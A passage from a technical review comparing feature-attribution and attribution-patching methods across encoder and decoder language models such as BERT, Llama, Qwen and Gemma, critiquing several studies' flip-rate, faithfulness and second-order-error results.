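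Two alternatives avoid the circularity. One is to delete the top-ranked features throughout the training data and train a new model, so that it learns from inputs with gaps. But the new model is not the one that needed explaining, and retraining a large language model for every method and cut-off is impractical. The other, used by Bastings and colleagues, is to plant a known shortcut, such as a word that always appears with one label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether each method ranks that word near the top. This provides a correct answer that does not depend on deletion, but only for the kind of shortcut that the researchers thought to plant.

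## Encoders and decoders: BERT and RoBERTa against Qwen and Llama

Moving from BERT to Llama usually means switching from an encoder to a decoder, from fine-tuning to prompting, and from a small model to one at least fifty times its size. Few studies compare attributions between these two kinds of model. Earlier studies compared BERT with the networks that came before it, and found that some attribution methods worked on one architecture but failed on another.

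### BERT against older networks

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which processes text through short sliding windows. They trained five copies of each to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. To test faithfulness, they masked a growing share of each text, starting with the highest-scored words, and tracked the classifier's performance. A good ranking makes performance fall early, so a smaller area under the performance curve is better.

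A gradient method had the smallest area in all nine combinations of architecture and task. For BERT on sentence pairs, the best gradient method had an area of 37.1, against 48.1 for LIME, 55.2 for occlusion and 56.1 for random scores. On film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores for BERT (49.1 against 49.3). Atanasova and colleagues also averaged faithfulness with four other properties, such as agreement with human annotators. On that average, LIME came first for BERT on sentence pairs and for the CNN on tweets, and gradient methods came first in the other seven.

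Occlusion's near-random result is surprising because the test resembles occlusion. But occlusion here replaced a word with a zero value, while the test used a mask token and removed at least a tenth of the text at a time.

All nine winners used a norm to reduce the gradient to one number per word. For one of their methods, Atanasova and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the embedding entry by entry, then either took the L2 norm of the resulting vector or averaged its entries. The average is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding divided by a constant, so it ranks words as gradient × input does. On BERT's sentence pairs, the L2 norm scored 37.1, while the average scored 57.0, which is slightly worse than random. Their conclusion that gradient methods perform best therefore holds on BERT for the norms but not for gradient × input.

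Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found the same split with planted shortcuts. They inserted invented tokens into film reviews, short review sentences and Wikipedia comments, and trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on the mixture. Depending on the version, the label was decided by one token, by whether two tokens were both present, or by the order of two tokens. The classifiers labelled at least 99.7 percent of the planted test examples correctly, while classifiers trained without these tokens scored 50 percent, so the first group must have relied on the tokens.

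Precision here is the share of planted tokens among the one or two top-ranked tokens, depending on how many tokens the shortcut has. The table averages it over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The integrated gradients row uses logits, and the LIME row uses 3,000 samples.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm ($p=2$) | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
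| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.83 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly every planted token, while gradient × input missed more than half. Gradient × input did better on the LSTM. A norm has an advantage with two-token shortcuts because a signed score may rank one of the tokens last. But gradient × input also did badly on BERT when there was only one token to find, with precisions from 0.29 to 0.59. The biggest difference on BERT is between two gradient methods, so whether "gradients" still work on a new model depends on which score is used.

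LIME was the most stable method across the two architectures, although its average on BERT fell to 0.68 with 100 samples. Integrated gradients did best on BERT with the mask token as its baseline, a token that Llama lacks. Bastings and colleagues ran each configuration once, on a single trained model, so small differences in the table mean little.

The two studies have matching results for BERT but not for the LSTM, where norms also performed best in Atanasova and colleagues' study. Which method performs best therefore depends as much on the test as on the architecture.

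Bastings and colleagues suspect that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy. If this is right, gradient norms ought to work on Llama and Qwen, which also have residual connections, but results for gradients on decoders have been uneven. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention weights and a gradient score on seven decoders of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept only the top-scoring fifth of the tokens and counted how often these preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size, so chance is 50 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient score beat the random set 97 percent of the time on sentence pairs and 46 percent of the time on short review sentences. Across both scores, 18 of 56 combinations fell below 50 percent, and most of these used gradients.

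Basu and Chakraborty's results also depended on how they removed the remaining words. When they deleted those words from sentence pairs, attention weights in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86 percent. When they instead replaced the words with words from other texts, that rate fell to 43 percent, while the gradient's win rate fell only from 84 to 83 percent.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

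Where gradients did worse than random, Basu and Chakraborty often found that the highest-scoring word was a function word at the start of the sentence, such as "a". A method may favour such words regardless of what the model relies on. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) designed an experiment to measure this bias.

Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder, on meaningless strings of 20 tokens with random labels. ModernBERT encodes positions differently from BERT and was trained on more varied data. Since no token or position carries information about the label, an attribution method without preferences should give its top score to every position about equally often. They measured how far the actual distribution of top scores across positions was from an even one, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. They did the same for kinds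 of token, and repeated everything with ten random seeds and six attribution methods.

Averaged over methods and datasets, position preference fell from 0.27 for BERT to 0.17 for ModernBERT, while token preference rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The trade-off was sharpest for the plain gradient. On strings of distinct punctuation marks, its position preference fell from 0.44 to 0.05, while its preference for particular marks rose from 0.34 to 0.56. A researcher who checked only for position effects would have missed this rise and concluded that the newer model fixed the problem.

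Some of this position preference may come from the models themselves, since even a classifier that performs at chance may actually give early tokens more weight. But that cannot explain why methods differ on the same model, and the other five methods had position preferences of only 0.23 to 0.31 on BERT's punctuation strings. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not help detect the problem because both were close to zero for every method.

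Kamp and colleagues then tested real text, using classifiers that detected causal statements almost perfectly. They presented each set of three sentences in all six possible orders, so that no position was more informative than another. BERT's top scores fell more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without a causal statement. ModernBERT's were spread more evenly overall.

Preferences like these also matter for stability, because a method that always gave its top score to the first word would be almost perfectly stable but useless as an explanation.

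### Flip rates in six models

The most direct comparison of encoders and decoders measures stability. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, considered companies that can reach a model only through an interface, without access to gradients. They scored the words of a text by leave-one-out deletion, using the predicted label's probability, and noted the top word. They then edited the text and did the same again. The flip rate is the share of $N$ texts whose top word changed:

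$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{top}(x_i) \neq \text{top}(\tilde{x}_i)\big]$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the edited version of $x_i$. The edits were swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. With three strengths (5, 10 and 20 percent of the characters or words), that makes 18 settings. Zhang and colleagues applied them to 200 texts from each of three datasets (short film-review sentences, news items and full film reviews) on six models, which gives 64,800 cases.

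BERT and RoBERTa returned label probabilities from a classification layer. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 a fixed prompt and read the probabilities of the label words from the next-token distribution.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Share of labels that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
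| RoBERTa | 0.125 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 8 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | 70 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

The decoders average 0.125, which is 73 percent below the encoders' 0.470, and the gap appears on all three datasets. An explanation ought to change when the prediction changes, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the models using only cases where the label stayed the same, and found nearly the same gap.

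Nearly all of the gap in flip rate between encoders and decoders comes from edits that damage the text. Deleting words gave a flip rate of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, and shuffling gave 0.692 and 0.221. Synonyms and back-translation gave about 0.03 for encoders and 0.02 for decoders. These rates are strangely low for back-translation, which normally rewords and reorders a sentence.

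Zhang and colleagues recommend decoders, preferably large ones, where auditors need consistent explanations. The results support that advice less firmly than the size of the gap suggests.

### Is it the architecture?

The smallest decoder in the study has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they did not separate architecture from scale. They point out that Qwen 7B and Llama 8B have almost the same flip rate, but this only shows that two decoder families behave alike at one size.

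Their own figures show how much size might explain. Llama's flip rate falls from 0.150 at 8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion. If it follows a power law, it is proportional to $N^{-0.27}$, where $N$ is now the number of parameters, and a Llama-like decoder of BERT's size would have a flip rate of

$$0.150 \times \left(\frac{8}{0.11}\right)^{0.27} \approx 0.48$$

BERT's actual flip rate is 0.475. The same calculation from the two Qwen models gives about 0.52. Two points per family are few for extrapolating so far, and the close match is probably partly luck. Still, the data do not rule out that size alone produces the whole gap.

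Other evidence on size is mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite Heyen and colleagues, who found LIME more faithful on larger versions of the encoder DeBERTa, across sizes from 22 to 304 million parameters, though comprehensiveness scores did not improve. They also cite Zhou and colleagues, who found no clear difference in faithfulness between RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, and the decoder Vicuna, with 13 billion.

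Suitable models for a cleaner test already exist. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same recipe. The two models in a pair differ only in their attention pattern and in whether they learn to fill in masked words or predict the next one. A researcher could fine-tune both models in a pair on the same task and compare their flip rates. The models would still differ in ability, since the encoders were better at classification than decoders of the same size.

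Zhang and colleagues' two groups of models also differed in prompting. The decoders received instructions around the text, which stayed intact in every edit, whereas the encoders received only the damaged text.

The encoders' labels were also oddly stable. RoBERTa kept its label in nearly all of its 10,800 cases, even though some texts had lost a fifth of their words, and BERT did the same on short review sentences. A working sentiment classifier would normally change its label for at least a few such texts. This may be because nobody had trained the encoders' classification layers for these tasks. An untrained layer gives nearly the same output for any text, so its leave-one-out scores are tiny and the top word is close to arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues mention that encoders met accuracy thresholds in their own human-resources and compliance work, but they describe no fine-tuning for the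 benchmark and report no accuracy for any of the six models. They interpret the same results as an "Inconsistency Paradox", in which a model's label is robust but its reasoning is unstable. Publishing the accuracies would show which interpretation is right.

### Ties and shifting positions

When several words tie for the highest score, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost, so that arbitrary ordering does not inflate the flip rate. This rule could make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose a decoder favours "positive" over "negative" by a logit difference of 15, and deleting any single word leaves a difference of at least 12. The probability of "positive" then stays above 0.99999. If the software rounds to four decimals, every word scores exactly zero and the rule selects the first word. It selects the first word again after most edits, so the flip rate is close to zero even though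 the scores contain no information.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated that very confident predictions might distort the result, so they gave figures for cases where the predicted label did not change. But very confident predictions are the least likely to change, so that filter keeps them in. They also compared the five highest-scored words before and after each edit. The Jaccard coefficient was 0.85 to 0.89 for decoders and 0.60 to 0.62 for encoders, but ties could fill the top five with the first five words in the same way. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often scores tied. Counting the ties would show whether this is a real problem, and scoring words by logit differences would avoid most of it.

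The flip rate is also in doubt because Zhang and colleagues describe a flip as a change in the highest-scored word, but their formula defines $\text{top}(x)$ as that word's position. If "gorgeous" scores highest both before and after "The" is deleted from "The film was a gorgeous surprise", the formula still counts a flip because "gorgeous" moves from fifth position to fourth.

If the study's program follows the formula, word deletion raises the flip rate of any model whose top word is far from the start. At the three strengths in the study, a top word that is tenth in the text would keep its position only about 38 percent of the time on average. For the decoders to have a flip rate of 0.198, their top words would then have to be mostly among the first few words, which is where the tie rule puts them. If the program compares the words themselves instead of their positions, this problem goes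 away, but a typo inside the top word may then count as a flip.

### Stability under one method

Zhang and colleagues did not run any gradient methods, so their results cannot show whether gradient and perturbation methods agree more closely in decoders than in encoders. They also acknowledge that an explanation can be stable and still misleading.

To check their choice of method, they ran LIME on 180 cases with BERT and short review sentences. LIME's flip rate was 0.744, against 0.589 for leave-one-out on the same cases. They conclude that the instability comes from the architecture rather than the explainer. But LIME's random sampling also causes flips. They also report no LIME results for decoders, so the check cannot show that the gap between encoders and decoders would remain under a different method.

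Work on images gives a reason not to assume that it would. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three convolutional networks to classify chest X-rays and compared the image regions that each method highlighted before and after fine-tuning. They used only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times. They measured the overlap between the two sets of regions, where 1 means identical.

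| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients, but InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which is an overstatement because ResNet50V2 is the least stable under both. They also measure stability under further training, not under edits to the input. A large gap, like the one between ResNet50V2 and the others, may persist under a different method, and the gap between Zhang and colleagues' encoders and decoders is also large. The smaller differences among the decoders are more likely to change.

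Zhang and colleagues' six language models all have open weights, so researchers could make the missing comparison by running the gradient norm and gradient × input on the same 64,800 cases. They could then measure each method's flip rate and its agreement with the leave-one-out scores.

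## Gradient estimates against activation patching in five model families

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect that activation patching measures, so any gap between their scores is an error in the estimate. Gradient × input and occlusion measure different things, so they can give a word different scores without either being wrong. Comparing attribution patching with activation patching is therefore the most direct check of a gradient method across model families.

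Researchers accept some error from gradient estimates because measuring every effect takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and activation patching needs a separate run for each. The studies below treat activation patching results as correct, although those results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt.

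### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, in which a prompt names two people and one of them gives something to the other:

> After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. In the paired prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the correct continuation is "John". The prompts are otherwise identical, so a researcher can swap activations position by position. The usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

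Suppose this difference is 3 on the first prompt and falls to 1 when one attention block's output comes from the paired prompt. Activation patching then gives the block an effect of −2. Attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the block's output by the gradient, might estimate −1.8. The earlier Eiffel Tower example patched a clean activation into a corrupted run. Here the patch goes the other way, and the gradient comes from the original prompt.

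### Eight models from four families

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on 100 such pairs. In each model they scored the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks. The table gives the Pearson correlation between attribution patching and activation patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
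|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

Results vary about as much within a family as between families. For attention outputs, the GPT-2 models range from 0.461 to 0.979 and the two Qwen2 models from 0.395 to 0.933, while the averages of the four families all lie between 0.66 and 0.94. The family averages differ more for feed-forward outputs, from 0.25 for GPT-2 to 0.91 for Gemma 2, but the Gemma 2 figure comes from a single model and may not be typical of Gemma.

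Models of similar size from different families can have very similar correlations. GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B all have roughly 350 to 500 million parameters, and their residual stream correlations are 0.671, 0.695 and 0.684. But size doesn't explain all the variation in the table. From the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest, the feed-forward correlation rises from 0.195 to 0.551 and then falls to 0.006.

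Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers, so a few bad estimates can bring it near zero even when most are accurate. Suppose five components have true effects of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and attribution patching estimates the first as 10 and the rest correctly. The correlation drops from 1 to −0.45. GPT-2 small may be an example. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, found that this model's first feed-forward block acts as an extension of the embedding, and that linear estimates there can be unstable. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found the estimates less reliable at that block. A rank correlation for each model would show whether one block or many caused the low values.

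Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so an estimate that doubled every effect would still score 1. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between components instead of the components themselves. The two methods' scores had an $R^2$ of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They suspected from the slope that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. A slope of 0.53 with a correlation of 0.52 means that the standard deviations are almost equal, so the low slope comes from scatter and is not evidence of a general doubling.

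### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching as a more accurate estimate for the same compute. It keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$(\mathbf{h}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho$$

The coefficient comes from an ordinary backward pass with certain quantities held constant. The choice of quantities depends on the model's parts.

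| Part of the model | Rule | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the number that the layer divides by as a constant | All four |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Treat it as multiplication by a constant factor | All four |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient | All four |
| Multiplicative gate | Halve the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention weights | Treat them as constants | None |

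The rule for activation functions shows why this can help. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If a patch raises $x$ from −1 to 1, the output rises by exactly 1. The gradient at $x=-1$ is −0.083, so it predicts a change of −0.17, which has the wrong sign. The rule uses $\Phi(-1) = 0.159$ as the coefficient instead and predicts a change of 0.32, which is too small but positive.

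Unlike GPT-2 and Pythia, newer models such as Qwen2 and Gemma 2 have gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two vectors entry by entry. In the earlier example of the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), halving the gradient lowers each gradient × input score from 1 to ½, which matches integrated gradients and Shapley values.

The new estimates correlated better with activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching already had a correlation of 0.979.

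| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.884 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.898 | 0.986 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.922 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

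Every model except Qwen2-7B now has a feed-forward correlation of at least 0.948, so most of the earlier differences between families came from the estimate and could be fixed. Qwen2-7B also improved, but its correlations are still only 0.55 to 0.62. Neither the family nor the rules can explain this, because Qwen2-0.5B shares both and reaches 0.92 to 0.98. Size is a plausible cause, since Qwen2-7B is by far the largest of the eight models, but one large model isn't enough to tell. Anyone who plans to use relevance patching on a model of 7 billion parameters or more should first compare it with activation patching on some of the components.

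It also takes some work to set up, since someone has to choose rules for each architecture. A new kind of layer needs a new rule, whereas attribution patching works on any model with gradients.

### Is normalisation to blame?

Nanda suggested that attribution patching works poorly in the residual stream because the activations there are large and pass through LayerNorm, which is nonlinear. LayerNorm discards the length of its input vector, so the gradient is zero when a patch changes the residual stream along its current direction, even if the patch reverses the vector and changes the output completely.

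Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in each of GPT-2 small's LayerNorms with a fixed number, which made the LayerNorms linear. They did this one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model in between so that it could adapt. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms intact. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 indirect-object prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer.

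Removing the nonlinearity did not reduce the error, which was 0.026 higher on average over layers in the model without it, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching.

If normalisation causes little of the error, as their result suggests, the rule for activation functions probably accounts for most of relevance patching's gain over attribution patching on GPT-2 small. On GPT-2, relevance patching differs from attribution patching only in its rules for normalisation and activation functions, and it raised the residual-stream correlation of GPT-2 small from 0.753 to 0.968. However, fine-tuning may have changed the model in other ways, so running relevance patching with one rule at a time would be a better test.

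### The second-order error

Kramár and colleagues had already identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. In the first, an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token. The softmax is flat there, so the gradient is close to zero, although a large enough change would move the attention elsewhere. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

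In the second case, a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5 percent, the estimate of that effect becomes −0.9975 and the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. To break up such cancellations, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

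Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derived a more general expression for the error. Let $a$ be a component's activation, $\delta$ the change that the patch makes to it, and $M$ the output measure. The true effect is $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. Now follow the measure along the straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$ by defining $g(t) = M(a+t\delta)$. The slope at the start is $g'(0) = \nabla M \cdot \delta$, which is the attribution-patching estimate $\hat\Delta$. The second derivative at the start is $g''(0) = \delta^\top H \delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Taylor's theorem then gives

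$$\Delta = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi$$

If the Hessian changes along the line at a rate of at most $L$, the remainder $\Phi$ is no larger than $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$. Attribution patching leaves out both the second-order term and the remainder. Doubling the patch doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term, so larger patches tend to have larger relative errors.

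For example, take $M(a) = a^3$ and a patch that moves $a$ from 1 to 2. The true effect is $8 - 1 = 7$. The slope at 1 is 3, so attribution patching gives 3. The second derivative there is 6, so the second-order term adds 3 and brings the estimate to 6. The remainder is 1, which equals the bound.

Storing the Hessian of an activation with 4,096 entries would take almost 17 million numbers, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. A program can compute this product with one extra backward pass by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$. The correction can be inaccurate when the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang developed a version that splits the patch into $K$ equal steps and corrects each one. This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. With two steps, the estimate in the example is 6.75 instead of 6, and the error falls from 1 to 0.25.

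They applied the single-step correction to several kinds of component on factual prompts, such as unfinished factual statements. The table gives the median relative error in percent.

| Component | Model | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| | Pythia-410M | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 7.4 | 0.8 |
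| Neurons, before the activation function | GPT-2 small | 32.8 | 12.1 |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4 | 15.6 |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Whole feed-forward output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 15.7 |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1 | 14.2 |
| | Pythia-410M | 45.4 | 13.6 |

The error depends far more on the kind of component than on the model family. It is between 4 and 8 percent for attention heads in four families, and above 40 percent for the residual stream in the two families where that was tested. This fits the derivation, because patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed so far at that position, which is a much larger change than patching one head.

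In Zhang and Wang's results for neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error is 35.2 percent for a patch before the activation function and 4.3 percent for a patch after it. Both patches pass through the same later layers, so most of the difference must come from the activation function itself. Zhang and Wang, however, attribute most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network and little to the patched component's own activation function.

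Their argument relies on testing a purely local correction, $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, where $f$ is the activation function and $z$ its input. This correction had errors of over 750 percent, but as written it omits how strongly the neuron's output affects the final measure. By the chain rule, the local part of the error is this correction multiplied by that effect, so the test doesn't rule out the activation function as the main cause. For whole-block outputs and the residual stream, however, which come after their own layer's activation function, the error must arise later in the network.

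### A warning score for bad estimates

The second-order term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A higher score means a less reliable estimate. In the example above, the score is $3/3 = 1$, which correctly indicates that the error may be as large as the estimate.

They tested the score on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50 percent. A randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With a cut-off of 0.3, the score flagged 40 percent of all estimates, including 89 percent of the bad ones, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 3 percent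 of the unflagged estimates were bad. The score is therefore better at identifying good estimates than bad ones.

Most of its mistakes are on small patches. When Zhang and Wang sorted components into quarters by the size of $\delta$, the 70 percent figure rose above 97 percent in all but the lowest quarter, in every model they tested. The same happened when they sorted by true effect. Sorting by $\delta$ is more useful in practice, because a user knows $\delta$ before running activation patching.

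They recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a cut-off. On GPT-2 small, this kept 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the compute. But the score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate, so computing it already produces the single-step correction, and adding that to the estimate takes almost no extra compute. The 28 percent seems to leave out the compute needed for the score. Correcting selectively does save compute with the multi-step version, because each further step requires new passes through the network.

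### Tasks and families

To compare families, Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects for each model and task, averaged the absolute errors of the estimated effects, and divided that average by the range of the true effects. They used the indirect-object task, factual recall, and a Greater-Than task in which the model completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the table, the first number is the error of attribution patching in percent, and the second is the error after a five-step correction.

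| Model | Indirect objects | Factual recall | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1 → 3.0 | | 44.1 → 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 18.0 | 68.7 → 64.4 | 35.7 → 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 → 2.9 | 41.6 → 32.1 | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 → 6.6 | 51.7 → 40.7 | |
| Gemma 2 9B | | 60.8 → 56.9 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 3.5 | 53.2 → 48.7 | 19.5 → 6.5 |

The error of attribution patching depends more on the task than on the model family. It is 15 to 22 percent on indirect objects and 42 to 69 percent on factual recall. On the indirect-object task, the error differs by less than 8 percentage points between models, while for the same model it is 27 to 46 points higher on factual recall. Model size has little effect on the indirect-object task, where Llama with 8 billion parameters has almost the same error as GPT-2 small with 124 million. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the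 poor correlations of Qwen2-7B, although the two studies used different components and measures.

The corruption also differs between tasks. For indirect objects, Zhang and Wang swapped the names, but for the other two tasks they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one from the vocabulary. A random token can put the prompt out of distribution, so the high errors on factual recall could come from the random tokens as much as from the task.

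Further tests used the same corruption on both tasks, but they used different models and measured the median error over all components. When the replacement came from another prompt, the error on indirect objects was 4.9 percent for GPT-2 small and 13.3 percent for Pythia-410M, and the error on factual recall was 17.0 percent for Gemma 2 2B. The error is still highest on factual recall, but the Pythia-410M error is close. Running both corruptions on both tasks in one model, with the top-five measure, would separate the two explanations.

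A more basic problem is that the corrections barely reduce the errors on factual recall. Integrating the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$ gives the true effect exactly if the steps are small enough, so both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should approach zero error. But in Pythia-410M, the multi-step correction still has an error of 64.4 percent on this task, and integrated gradients with ten steps has an error of 63.9 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, the errors are 40.7 and 40.6 percent. Since both methods approximate the same integral and have nearly equal errors, they are probably both close to its exact value, which would mean that the integral doesn't match the measured effect.

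More steps did not make integrated gradients more accurate on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M either. The error was 17.3 percent with ten steps and 18.5 percent with 35, so it is unlikely to come from approximating a curve with straight lines. Rounding is one possible source, since Zhang and Wang used full precision only for gradients.

If so, much of the error on factual recall does not come from using gradients as a linear estimate. The five-step correction removed 4 to 11 percentage points of error on factual recall and 4 to 16 on indirect objects. Counting only the error that the correction can remove, factual recall is no harder for attribution patching than the indirect-object task.

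Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings of components. It is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, $\tau$ between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.65 on indirect objects and 0.72 on factual recall, so factual recall had the better ranking despite its larger top-five error. On indirect objects, $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.65 for Gemma, with Llama 3.1 8B at 0.41 and GPT-2 small at 0.57. The models therefore differ more in how well attribution patching ranks their heads than in its top-five error. The single-step correction changed these values by at most 0.015.

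Attribution patching can rank components well overall and still miss an important one. In GPT-2 small, one head in the fifth layer detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest effect of all 144 heads on the indirect-object task. Its true effect is 0.765, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would lose it. The single-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the head's reliability score of 1.32 is far above the cut-off. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that the errors concentrate in a few components and recur across prompts of the same task.

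### An inconsistent Gemma result

The table above omits the Greater-Than result that Zhang and Wang report for Gemma 2 2B. They give an error of 7.41 percent for attribution patching and 0.62 percent after the single-step correction, and present this as one of their strongest results. But they also note under the same results that Gemma cannot do the task, because it requires patching a two-digit number as a single token and Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers.

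The values may belong to another experiment. In the general test of attention heads on factual prompts, Gemma 2 2B had median errors of 7.4 percent without the correction and 0.8 percent with it. The first number matches and the second is close.

The note also conflicts with the description of the corruption. In "The war lasted from the year 1732", the token at position 3 is a word near the start, not part of the year. If the experiment replaced that token, splitting the year would not have prevented the replacement, and the Greater-Than results for the other models would measure the effect of a damaged sentence opening rather than the effect of a different year. Until this conflict is resolved, the Greater-Than column is weak evidence about how a model compares numbers, and the Gemma result should not count as evidence about the Gemma family.

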